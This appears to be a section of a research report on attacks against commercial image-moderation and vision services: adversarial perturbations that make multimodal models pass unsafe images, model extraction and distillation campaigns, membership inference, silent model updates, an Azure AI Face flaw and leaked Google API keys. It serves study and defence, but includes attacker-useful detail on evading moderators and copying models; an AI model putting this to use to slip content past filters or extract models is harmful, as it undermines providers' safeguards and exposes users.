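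In the test by Jia and colleagues, the target model described both the altered picture and the target picture in no more than 25 words. Another model, GPT-4o, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. Nie and colleagues used nearly the same procedure. They instructed the rating model to give ratings between 0.5 and 0.7 only to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details.

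This standard is lenient in that a description can pass while still containing much of the original picture. When Nie and colleagues tried to turn a motorboat into sheep in a field, several models described sheep inside a vehicle, and some mentioned the Yamaha name from the boat. Others called the picture surreal or manipulated. Success rates fell steadily as the required rating rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and for many models they were close to zero at the strictest settings.

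Accidental similarity hardly inflates the results. In Jia and colleagues' main test, one older attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time on the six commercial models, with the same pairs of pictures and the same judge. That figure would be much higher if the judge often rated unrelated descriptions as similar.

How a model is questioned also affects an attack's success rate. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested one attack on commercial models with two types of question. The attack succeeded 66.0% of the time when the models were asked whether the image was a photo of its true subject, and 75.0% of the time when they were asked an open question. Moderation is usually closer to the first case, since it involves checking whether a picture contains something in particular.

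### From wrong descriptions to moderation decisions

Most of these tests used ordinary photographs, such as a butterfly or a toy fire engine, and didn't measure whether an image could get past a moderation filter. A success rate for changing descriptions therefore doesn't necessarily apply to moderation. An attack passes the similarity test if the model describes sheep in a boat, but if the model describes a kitchen with blood on the floor, the filter will probably still catch the picture. Moderation could also be easier to defeat, because the attacker doesn't need the description to match a particular target.

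Nie and colleagues tested moderation decisions on original and altered pictures from four UnsafeBench categories (illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content). They asked two multimodal models whether each picture contained the relevant type of unsafe content. GPT-5.5 detected it in 76.3% of the unaltered pictures on average, but in only 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models often justified the wrong answer with a harmless description, such as people walking near a wall.

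Both models missed many unsafe pictures before any attack, so a simple count of failures would overstate the effect of the perturbation. After allowing for this, GPT-5.5 must have missed at least 88% of the pictures it had caught before they were altered, and Claude at least 98%. The simple colour changes that Alecci and colleagues tried on the same collection got at most 35% of flagged pictures past OpenAI's moderation service. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but the computed perturbations were clearly much more effective.

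This test closely resembles the setup of a business that gives a general multimodal model its written policy and asks for a verdict. The result applies less directly to specialised detectors such as SafeSearch or Rekognition, which may use different encoders and training data. It also assumes that the model receives the attacker's file unaltered, whereas many sites shrink or convert uploads first. An attacker with an account at the same provider could prepare several versions of a picture offline, apply the likely conversions, and spend a few cents testing which one still works.

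## Attempts to copy a model or learn its training data through its API

An attacker with a copy of a service's model would not need to find a public surrogate that resembles it. They could also test any number of altered pictures without paying for queries or attracting attention. A business could use a copy to avoid the provider's fees.

The most direct way to copy a model is to steal the file that stores its parameters. A thief would have to break into the provider's systems or get help from an employee, but would then have the exact model without using the API. A customer who sees only the API's answers can try to calculate the parameters from them, or can train a new model to give similar answers.

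A customer cannot work out a model's exact parameters from its answers alone, because different sets of parameters can produce identical behaviour, as Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. In a typical network, doubling the parameters that feed into one unit and halving those that carry its output onward leaves every answer unchanged. At best, a customer can calculate a model that behaves exactly like the original.

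### Calculating the parameters

For simple models, this is easy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated it on logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds a constant to the total and converts the result to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of input numbers, w is the list of weights, and β is the constant. The attacker chooses x and the service returns p, so the attacker can undo the last step:

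ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Each query gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough.

Suppose a logistic regression model has two inputs. The attacker sends (0, 0) and gets a probability of 0.269. Its log-odds are −1, so the bias β is −1. Sending (1, 0) returns 0.731, with log-odds of 1, so the first weight is 2. Sending (0, 1) returns 0.119, with log-odds of −2, so the second weight is −1, and the attacker now has all three of the model's parameters.

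Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries to copy models with two possible answers. They also copied a model that classified handwritten digits on Amazon Machine Learning, a service that let customers train models on their own data. This took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. When a model returned only labels, their best method for two-answer models took about 50 times as many queries, which would still have cost very little.

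The researchers attacked only tiny models that they had trained in their own accounts. The digit model had 64 inputs and ten possible answers, and therefore 650 parameters. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, they used 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, to reach more than 99.9% agreement. ResNet-50, a common image network, has about 25.6 million parameters. At the same ratio, copying it would take about 128 million queries and cost about $128,000 at Amazon's starting price. Even then, the calculation could easily produce a wrong solution, because a neural network's equations are not linear.

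Jagielski and colleagues found a more exact method for networks with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line. If an attacker gradually changes one input into another, the network's output changes in a straight line too, except that it bends wherever a unit switches on or off. The change in slope at each bend reveals that unit's weights, apart from their sign, which the attacker works out separately.

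*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) extends exact recovery to deeper networks. The method recovers one layer at a time by comparing the outputs for pairs of inputs that differ in only a few entries. The paper's examples are fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives all of the previous layer's outputs. Image networks are typically structured differently.

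The method used by Jagielski and colleagues also requires raw outputs as 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Alibaba rounds its scores to two decimal places, and Google's SafeSearch returns only a word. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some networks are practically impossible to recover from queries, because part of their behaviour can be confined to a tiny region of possible inputs. In the worst case, a network only 30 units wide could take about 10²⁴ queries. Real image models may be easier to recover, but nothing in this research suggests that a customer could calculate the parameters of Rekognition or SafeSearch.

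### Training an imitation

Imitation is less exact but works on models of any size. The attacker trains a substitute model on the service's answers until its scores resemble the service's, often starting with a network already trained on public photographs.

The training program usually does this by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ sₖ(xᵢ) ln cₖ(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of images, and sₖ(xᵢ) and cₖ(xᵢ) are the scores that the service and the copy give label k on image xᵢ. Suppose the service scores a picture 0.9 for "violent" and 0.1 for "safe", while the copy gives 0.6 and 0.4. The loss for that picture is 0.55. If the copy also gave 0.9 and 0.1, the loss would fall to 0.33, the lowest possible value for this picture. The program repeatedly makes small changes to the copy's parameters to lower the average loss over the n images.

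An attacker can reduce the number of paid queries by also training the copy on images that are never sent to the API. In one method, MixMatch, the copy predicts labels for those images and learns from its predictions. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on small images of digits, with ten possible labels. After 250 queries, the copy was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the original model and 79% for a copy trained without the extra images. However, the attacker had the original model's training images (without their labels), which a commercial provider would not normally share.

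### Accuracy and fidelity

Fidelity is how often a copy gives the same answer as the original model, whether or not that answer is correct. Researchers also measure a copy's accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly.

Two models can be equally accurate without one being a close copy of the other. Suppose each answers yes or no to the same 100 images and gets 92 right. They agree on all 100 if they make mistakes on the same eight images, but on only 84 if their mistakes fall on 16 different images.

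Someone who copies a model to get a free moderation tool needs the copy to be accurate, and may even prefer that it avoid some of the original's mistakes. An uploader who wants a surrogate needs fidelity, meaning that the copy's outputs match the original's, particularly on unusual or altered pictures, because the copy is useful only if it fails where the original fails.

### A copy of Clarifai's moderator for $1.80

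Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *CloudLeak*, tried to copy the models behind commercial vision services. They started with networks trained on public images and, in most cases, retrained only the last few layers. They also altered the query images so that their copy was unsure how to classify them. Borderline images reveal much more about where a service draws the line between safe and unsafe than images it confidently rates as safe.

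The table shows the accuracy of each original model and two copies of it, at the largest number of queries in the main comparison. One copy was trained on unaltered images, and the other on images altered with a method called FeatureFool.

| Service | Queries and cost | Original | Copy from unaltered images | Copy from altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai: offensive images | 1,500, $1.80 | 92.1% | 76.1% | 91.6% |
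| Face++: facial emotions | 2,000, $1.00 | 72.1% | 58.1% | 70.8% |
| Microsoft: flowers | 2,550, $7.65 | 90.7% | 79.2% | 88.1% |
| Microsoft: traffic signs | 2,150, $2.15 | 77.9% | 70.0% | 76.1% |

Yu and colleagues had trained the two Microsoft models themselves, using the company's tool for custom models. The Clarifai and Face++ models were the companies' own, so they are better evidence about ready-made services. (Face++ is a Chinese face-analysis service.)

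The Clarifai result is the closest to an attack on a real moderation filter, but it doesn't show how closely the copy matched the original. The original made 79 mistakes on the 1,000 test images and the copy made 84, so they could have agreed on anywhere from 837 to 995 images. Yu and colleagues also give the copy a relative score of 99.46, which is its accuracy divided by the original's, not the rate at which the two agreed.

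A classifier trained without Clarifai's answers might have done just as well. The query images came from GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, and half of them were offensive. To assemble such a balanced set, the team must have known roughly which images were offensive, so it could have trained a network on those labels without using Clarifai. The team doesn't report trying this. The copy trained on unaltered images doesn't show how such a network would have done, because it also learned from Clarifai's answers. The altered images may have helped mainly by making the training set more varied, as Yu and colleagues suggest, and they might have done that with labels from any source.

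Jagielski and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a different model, which had been trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They trained one network on that model's predictions for the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, and another of the same design on ImageNet's own labels. By a lenient measure that considers the five highest-ranked labels, the first network agreed with the original model on 96.2% of test images. The second agreed with it on 95.1%, even though it was trained without the original's predictions.

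The models therefore agreed mostly because they had learned the same task. The same may be true of the Clarifai copy, since two competent models have few ways to differ when they only decide whether an image is offensive. For $1.80, the team got a good filter for offensive images, but not necessarily a close copy of Clarifai's. The difference matters less to Clarifai if the person copying its model only wants to avoid its fees.

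### Copies of services that read facial expressions

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured fidelity directly by copying services that assign emotions to photographs of faces. The study used 80% of each photo collection to train a copy and the rest to test it. On RAFDB, a collection that provided about 12,000 queries, fidelity ranged from 63.5% for Amazon to 84.0% for Microsoft. Other results for Microsoft in the same paper were 84% to 85%.

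The Amazon and Microsoft figures come from different kinds of data. Microsoft had withdrawn its emotion feature to prevent misuse, so Liang and colleagues had to use archived answers, which contained only the highest score for each picture. They divided the remaining probability equally among the other emotions. In 2023, they collected Amazon's scores for every emotion. Amazon also uses eight emotions, while Microsoft and the photo collections use seven. The 20-point difference therefore doesn't prove that Amazon protected its model better.

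The Microsoft results do show how quickly a copy improves. The costs in the table assume $1 per 1,000 queries.

| Queries | Cost | Fidelity | Fidelity with MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | $0.26 | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| 1,024 | $1.02 | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| 4,096 | $4.10 | 81.4% | 82.5% |
| 8,192 | $8.19 | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| About 12,200 | $12.20 | 84.4% | Not tested |

Most of the result came from the first thousand queries, and the last few thousand added about one percentage point. MixMatch helped much less here than in the test by Jagielski and colleagues, although it raised fidelity to Amazon's service by about six points on a smaller collection.

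The design of the copy made little difference, so an attacker doesn't need to know what kind of network the provider uses. GoogLeNet, a fairly small network, did about as well as much larger ones, and versions of ResNet with different depths and widths were within 0.6 points of each other. The training algorithm mattered more. Stochastic gradient descent, an older algorithm, gave 56% fidelity to Amazon's service, while newer ones gave 63% to 64%.

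The choice of photographs can matter even more. A copy of Amazon's service trained on KDEF, a collection in which people pose with exaggerated expressions, matched the original on 78% of other KDEF pictures but only 34% of those in RAFDB, which are more natural. A copy trained on EXPW, a larger collection of ordinary photographs, matched Amazon's service on 57% of the RAFDB pictures. If someone copied a moderation service using one website's pictures, the copy could likewise differ from the original on another site's uploads.

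### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the task. Clarifai's service returned one of two answers, so random guessing would match it half the time, compared with about 14% of the time for seven emotions. Sadness is also often hard to distinguish from a neutral expression, so two models are more likely to label the same face differently.

The two studies also used different measures, and Liang and colleagues seem to have misread the earlier study. They say that Yu and colleagues achieved 81% fidelity and 58% accuracy against Face++. The 58% is the accuracy of the copy trained on unaltered images. Dividing it by the original's accuracy of 72.1% gives the 81%, which is therefore another ratio of accuracies rather than a measure of agreement between the copy and the original. It can't be meaningfully compared with the 74% fidelity that Liang and colleagues'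 own copy of Face++ reached on the same kind of posed photographs.

Yu and colleagues always started with a trained network, while Liang and colleagues usually started with random parameters. When Liang and colleagues started with a trained network, fidelity for face images rose only slightly, but they had thousands of queries to learn from. A trained network probably matters more when there are only 1,500 queries, because it can already recognise shapes and textures.

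These differences don't fully explain the disagreement about altered images. In *CloudLeak*, Yu and colleagues found that altered images raised accuracy by 13 points for Face++ with 2,000 queries. Liang and colleagues tested two other ways to alter images with about the same number of queries. On one collection of faces, both lowered fidelity to Face++ from 68% to 48%. For Amazon, altered images helped on that collection but had mixed effects on RAFDB. Liang and colleagues did not test FeatureFool, but one of their methods, CW, had worked about as well as FeatureFool in Yu and colleagues' Face++ test. Altered images can help, but the large gains in *CloudLeak* are not a reliable guide to other services or collections.

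### How useful a copy is as a surrogate

Liang and colleagues also made adversarial examples on their copies and checked how often the original service gave the same answer as the copy. Amazon and Face++ did so only 13% to 24% of the time, not much better than guessing among seven or eight emotions. An uploader who would accept any wrong answer might succeed more often, because the original could be wrong in a different way from the copy. Still, even copies that agreed with a service on most ordinary photographs were poor at predicting its answers on altered ones.

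Jagielski and colleagues found a similar gap under conditions much more favourable to an attacker. They repeatedly trained copies of a model that recognised pictures of clothing, using the same images and answers but different random choices during training. The models agreed on about 93% of ordinary test images but only about 67% of adversarial examples. Even an attacker with the provider's entire training set would face this problem, because random choices during training affect how a network treats unusual inputs.

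An uploader trying to get past a multimodal moderator may gain little from copying it. The attacks by Jia and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues misled commercial models most of the time using free public networks instead of copies of those models.

### Rounded scores and changes over time

A provider might try to prevent copying by returning less precise scores. Liang and colleagues imitated Google's verbal ratings by dividing the scores from Amazon and Face++ into ranges and replacing each score with the middle of its range. For example, any score from 0.5 up to 0.7 became 0.6. This lowered fidelity to Amazon's service by an average of 1.7 points across four collections. For Face++, fidelity fell by up to one point on two collections and rose slightly on the other two.

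Withholding most of the scores has little effect either. When Jagielski and colleagues returned only the five highest probabilities out of 1,000, the copy's fidelity fell from 96.2% to 95.9%. Copying still works because the copy learns from thousands of different pictures, and the top labels contain most of the useful information. Attackers who repeatedly query the API to alter one picture until it evades the classifier depend much more on precise scores. Rounding scores may therefore make evasion harder but barely hinder copying.

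Liang and colleagues used an archive of about 1.8 million answers from 2020 to 2022 to test whether services became harder to copy over time, and found no clear trend. The largest change in the face tests was on the FER+ dataset, where fidelity to Microsoft's service rose by 5.9 points between 2020 and 2021. The service also became three points more accurate on those pictures, so Microsoft had probably improved its model and incidentally made it easier to copy. On the other two face datasets, fidelity rose by about one point or less.

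Liang and colleagues concluded that most providers had probably not introduced specific defences against copying. That is a reasonable guess, but the archive can't confirm it. For instance, a provider could have been blocking suspicious accounts without affecting the answers researchers had already collected.

### Learning about the training data

Copying a model can also help an attacker learn about the people whose data trained it, as Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that recognised 40 people. They used 41,216 queries to make a close copy, then searched for the image that the copy most strongly associated with each person. The search produced recognisable versions of all 40 faces. An earlier method that queried the original model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

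The model was simple, and each of its labels stood for one person. That made the attack much easier, because the image that best matched a label had to resemble that person. A general labelling service has labels such as "dog", and searching for the image that best matches that label would more likely produce a generic dog than a particular pet. The result is more relevant to a business that trains a custom model to recognise its own staff.

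Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. It works because models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues (2017) trained "shadow" models on data similar to the target's training data. They knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, so they could train another program to distinguish the shadow models' answers for those records from their answers for new ones. They then applied that program to the target's answers.

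The most striking results came from records of shopping purchases, not images. On these records, the attack was correct about 94% of the time for a model trained with Google's service and 74% for one trained with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Other tests used hospital stays, places people had visited, and census records. The image tests used handwritten digits and small photographs of objects and animals. For a digit model trained with Google's service, the attack did little better than guessing. Both services were tools for training custom models, not ready-made image labellers.

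A 74% success rate is also less useful than it sounds, because half of the records in these tests came from the training set. If only one in 1,000 candidate photos had been in a provider's training set, and the attack was right 74% of the time both for photos in the set and for photos outside it, fewer than one in 300 of the photos it flagged as training images would actually have been in the set.

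Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, measured how many training images an attack could identify while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 images that weren't in the training set. Their method found about 8% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It found about 28% in CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories and fewer examples of each. These attacks can therefore identify some training images with high confidence, even if they reveal nothing about most of the others.

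Carlini and colleagues tested their own models and trained many shadow models on very similar data. Someone checking whether AWS had trained Rekognition on a particular customer's photo would have neither AWS's training data nor a full set of probabilities. Membership inference is therefore a plausible risk for a custom model trained on a small, sensitive collection, but there is much less evidence that it would work on the large shared models behind general labelling services.

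### Large-scale copying in 2026

In 2026, AI companies reported copying efforts much larger than any of these experiments, but the targets were language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation, like imitation, means training one model on another's outputs. The three companies had not publicly responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google also reported in February that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to extract its reasoning.

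By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies of distillation attacks on Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Hacker News. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. The operators allegedly used stolen credit cards and API keys, and bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a campaign that began by early July. Its operators manipulated conversations so that the model would reproduce reasoning that OpenAI normally hides from users, but they did not break into OpenAI's systems.

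These reports show that some organisations are willing to copy models on a large scale and spread the work across many accounts. Each account in Anthropic's first report produced only about 670 exchanges on average, so per-account limits would have had little effect. Someone copying a vision service might not need many accounts, because Google's default limit would let one customer submit 16 million images in about six days. At Amazon's starting price, that many images would cost at most $16,000.

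The reports are much weaker evidence that anyone is copying vision services, because the campaigns sought reasoning, programming ability and software tool use. One answer from a language model can contain pages of worked reasoning for another model to learn from, whereas a moderation service returns a few labels and scores. Competitors also have less reason to copy a vision service because free image networks and labelled collections are available. The campaigns did target the kind of general multimodal model that some businesses use to moderate images, but image recognition was not among the reported aims.

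In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had reduced the amount of data that copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so part of the drop could be due to copiers getting better at hiding. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the reduction to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. A vision service has no comparable extra output to withhold, because customers pay for its labels and scores. Its provider would have to rely more on other measures, such as monitoring traffic for signs of copying.

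## Records of services in use: changed answers, software flaws and leaks

The archive that Liang and colleagues searched for defences against copying was originally built to find out whether commercial services give the same answer to the same input from one year to the next. Often they don't, because providers replace their models without changing the web address or price. A site that sets its thresholds in March may be relying on a different model by June.

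### The same pictures, months later

For *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues repeatedly sent the same photographs to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's vision services between April 2018 and March 2019. Their two larger sets contained 1,650 photographs from their own research group and 5,000 from the public COCO collection. They submitted each set 22 times, about eight days apart. At one service, the top label changed for 16.2% of the group's photographs and 5.9% of the COCO ones. They report no such changes at the other two.

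Cummaudo and colleagues withheld which company ran which service, but they quoted some of the product terms. The service with the changing labels called its feature "entity detection". The others used "image tagging", which is Microsoft's term, and "detect labels", the name of Amazon's operation, which leaves Google as the service with the changing labels. The team concluded that providers did not tell customers about such changes, and Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* list no new label model for those 11 months.

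Two of the services also changed the capitalisation of their labels during the study. A program that blocks pictures labelled "Gun" may stop blocking them when the service starts to return "gun".

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) is the larger archive and covers services that recognise images, speech or text. Between 2020 and 2022, performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and test dataset.

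On the 123,287 COCO images, the accuracy of Everypixel, a smaller tagging service, fell by more than 20 percentage points between October 2020 and February 2022, while Google's rose by about one point and Microsoft's by about ten. Chen and colleagues scored each picture by dividing the number of correct labels by the number of different labels in the service's answer and the true list combined. If a picture shows a person, a dog and a ball, a service that names all three scores 1. If an update makes it drop "ball", it scores 2/3, although both remaining labels are right. Chen and colleagues suspect that Everypixel's update lowered its score in this way, by removing labels with low confidence. In moderation, losing such a label could let through a picture that would otherwise have been blocked.

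Fewer than 30% of Everypixel's answers stayed the same, but under the paper's definition an answer counts as changed if even one label is added or dropped.

Accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change. Microsoft's emotion service correctly classified 71.7% of the 15,339 faces in one collection in 2020, 2021 and 2022, yet about 3% of its answers, or roughly 460 faces, differed between tests. The corrections and new mistakes must have nearly cancelled out, so a customer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed the changes.

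### A SafeSearch update and 552 pictures

Google has become better at warning customers. In February 2020, Google Cloud announced a SafeSearch upgrade after making it. In December 2024, it gave 90 days' notice of a new SafeSearch model. Customers could try the new model immediately, and for 90 days after the switch they could still use the old one by naming it in each request. But Google Cloud expects developers to check the release notes from time to time. A customer who never did would have started receiving the new model's answers in March 2025, and by mid-June could no longer go back.

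HUMAN Protocol's *Google Cloud Vision Evaluation* (2026), a guest post on the blog of a platform for paid online tasks, describes a small test that happens to cover that switch. The tester sent the same 552 images to SafeSearch in February 2025 and February 2026. Nearly all were harmless pictures of mice, but the tester added three sensitive images: a violent encounter between people, a provocative adult picture and a gun being fired. The tester counted an image as flagged if SafeSearch rated it POSSIBLE or higher in any of its five categories, which is close to the rule that Google Cloud once suggested for manual review.

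| HUMAN Protocol's test | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged, out of 552 | 17 | 436 |
| Harmless images flagged | 15 | 435 |
| Harmless images flagged as racy | 5 | 366 |
| Harmless images flagged as violent | 9 | 18 |
| Harmless images flagged as medical | 0 | 43 |
| Sensitive images caught, out of 3 | 2 | 1 |

A site that used this rule would have reviewed 79% of the pictures by hand, up from 3%. The new model is the most likely cause, although the test can't prove it.

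The result is weak evidence that SafeSearch got worse in general. The mouse pictures resemble one another, so a slight shift in how the model rates such pictures could move hundreds of them from UNLIKELY to POSSIBLE. According to HUMAN Protocol, dark tones, heavy shadows and unusual textures already made false alarms more likely in the first run. Three sensitive images are also far too few to measure how often the service misses such images. With the stricter cut-off of LIKELY, Google's service caught nearly all of Alecci and colleagues' pornographic pictures. The mouse test does show that an update can make a customer's review rule useless without any change by the customer.

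### Errors by group and type of content

An audit of a moderation service needs both a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless pictures that the service flags, and a miss rate, the share of prohibited pictures that it passes. In the second mouse test, the service flagged 435 of 549 harmless pictures (79%) and passed two of three prohibited ones. Auditors can compare these rates across groups of people or kinds of content.

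Much of the concern about false alarms involves pictures of women. A 2023 Guardian investigation found that commercial image services rated pictures of women as racier than pictures of men. Social networks appear to use such ratings to decide how widely to show a picture, so a false alarm can reduce someone's audience even if the picture stays up.

Newer evidence is less uniform. Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared two ways of detecting unsafe pictures. One measures how closely a picture resembles known concepts, and the other asks a multimodal model for a decision with written reasons. The researchers calculated false-alarm rates for pictures of men and women in a labelled set of web photographs. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. Models that gave written reasons were not consistently fairer. Changing models may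 therefore reverse a bias rather than remove it, so customers should measure it again after each change.

Detectors also miss some kinds of content more than others. Li and colleagues found in 2019 that detectors missed violence far more often than pornography. *What counts as harm?* (2026) examined violence in pornography by testing commercial image-recognition services on 100 thumbnails from pornographic videos. The services missed acts such as strangulation but flagged guns as violent. The paper attributes this to sexist assumptions in the training data, moderation standards centred on men, and biased developers, which it says together lead the systems to treat pornography and violence as mutually exclusive.

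The thumbnails are good evidence that the misses occurred but can't establish that explanation. Whatever the developers believed, strangulation may be harder for a network to recognise than a gun, because a gun is a distinct object that it can recognise in one frame, while strangulation depends on what one person's hands are doing to another. Either way, a site that allows pornography but bans violence can't rely on a general violence score to separate them.

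These image audits are far smaller than the best audit of text moderation. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial services with more than five million queries and found that they often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The method requires only black-box access, so researchers could run a similar audit on images. At Amazon's starting price, five million image queries would cost $5,000. Collecting and labelling enough suitable images would be harder than paying for the queries, particularly for content that is illegal to possess.

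### Retirement dates

Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator, its older moderation product, on March 15, 2027, and customers must move to Azure AI Content Safety before then. An older notice in Microsoft's *Content Moderator documentation* gives the deadline only as "by February 2027", so a cautious customer would finish by the end of January.

Customers who move to Content Safety have to switch to a new web address and, because the service grades pictures by severity, choose and test new thresholds. Those who also moderate text will lose Content Moderator's built-in list of forbidden terms, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, though they can supply their own.

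Some customers gave Content Moderator a library of images to match against. Microsoft stores these images as one-way hashes, which are strings computed from the images that nobody can turn back into them. Customers can export the image identifiers but not the images, so anyone who has not kept the originals will have to collect them again to build a new library elsewhere.

If a site misses the deadline and its program treats an error as the absence of a flag, it will start to publish everything.

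AWS has closed its bulk image moderation feature to new customers but still runs and supports it for existing ones (AWS, 2026). It has set no end date. Only accounts that had used the feature within the previous 12 months count as existing customers, so a business that opens a new account for a subsidiary can't assume that the account will have access. Ordinary single-image requests are unaffected.

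### A flaw in Azure AI Face

Changed answers are a by-product of normal maintenance. A software flaw can let an attacker past a service's access controls. Microsoft disclosed such a flaw in Azure AI Face, its face-recognition API, on January 29, 2025 (CVE-2025-21415).

GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, classifies the Azure AI Face flaw as "authentication bypass by spoofing". Authentication is the step in which a service checks who is making a request, and spoofing means supplying false evidence of identity. The category covers any forged identity, from a photograph held up to a camera to a faked network address. Microsoft has not published how this attack worked, and MSSP Alert's *Microsoft Patches Critical Azure AI Face Security Bug* reported that it was unclear whether deepfakes played any part.

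According to the record, an "authorized attacker" who already had low privileges, such as an ordinary account, could gain higher privileges over the network. The attack was simple and didn't require a victim to click on anything. If successful, it could seriously compromise the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.9 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 8.8. The two scores use the same formula and differ on one judgement. Microsoft decided that an attacker could reach beyond the Face service into other systems, and the NVD assumed that the damage would stay within it. The formula adds a number for how easy the attack is to one for how much harm it does. If the harm can spread, both numbers change slightly and the total is multiplied by 1.08. The result always rounds up:

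Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.11 + 6.05) = 9.89, or 9.9

NVD: 2.84 + 5.87 = 8.71, or 8.8

Microsoft knows how its internal systems connect, so its score is probably the better guide. STAR Labs' *Azure AI Face Service* (2025) gives a third score, 8.9, which is Microsoft's score after standard reductions because an official fix existed and the attack code was only a proof of concept.

Trackers disagree about whether anyone exploited the flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-4230 · Microsoft · Azure Ai Face Service* (2025) states that attackers had exploited it and that an exploit was public. The primary records contradict both statements. Microsoft's status for the flaw, which STAR Labs reproduces, is "Not Exploited". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded "Exploitation: none" on January 31, 2025, which under its scheme also means no proof of concept was public. AppSecure,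 a security company, adds that the flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

The confusion may come from the proof-of-concept code. BeyondMachines reported that Microsoft had confirmed such code existed, but a researcher can send working code to a company privately without anyone attacking a customer. The Positive Technologies entry is also not a careful summary, because it describes attackers raising their privileges "without authorization", whereas the official description requires an authorised attacker. The best reading is that nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. However, CISA made its assessment only two days after disclosure, and outsiders can't inspect the logs of a service that runs entirely on Microsoft's machines.

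Microsoft had already repaired its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and couldn't follow AppSecure's advice to patch immediately. The drawback is that customers can't tell from the record how long the flaw existed or whether it exposed any of their images.

Flaws of this kind also affect the general models that some businesses use for moderation. A second GCVE record describes a 2025 server-side request forgery vulnerability in Azure OpenAI that could raise an attacker's privileges. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a provider's server send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly.

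### Google keys in public web pages

An attacker who has a customer's credentials can misuse a service even if the provider's software has no flaws. In February 2026, Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that thousands of websites were exposing working credentials in their source code, mostly because their developers had followed Google's instructions.

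For years, Google told developers that its API keys, which begin with "AIza", only identified a project for billing, and in its Google Maps guide it told them to paste a key directly into a web page. But if a developer creates an unrestricted key for a map and a colleague later enables the Gemini API in the same project, that key also gives access to Gemini. Google sent no warning when this happened.

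Leon's team at Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that also gave access to Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The team used it to retrieve a list of Gemini models.

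Truffle Security sells a scanner for leaked keys, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the count is easy to interpret because the team checked that the keys worked. It measures only exposure, and Leon doesn't report that anyone had misused these keys.

A thief who copied one could use up the customer's request allowance, as with other stolen credentials, and could do two further kinds of damage:

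- **Read stored data.** Leon says the key opens the files and cached material that a project has uploaded for Gemini. A site that uploads users' pictures there for moderation could expose them for as long as they remain.
- **Run up charges.** Leon estimates that heavy use of Gemini could cost the victim thousands of dollars a day. Unrestricted keys work for every API in a project that accepts them, so the thief could also send pictures to Cloud Vision. At Google's default limit and list price, that would cost about $3,900 a day.

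Cloud Vision itself would reveal less. Google doesn't keep images from immediate requests, so a thief who can only send new pictures can't retrieve old ones. The danger grows when a business adds a general model to a project it set up years earlier for something harmless.

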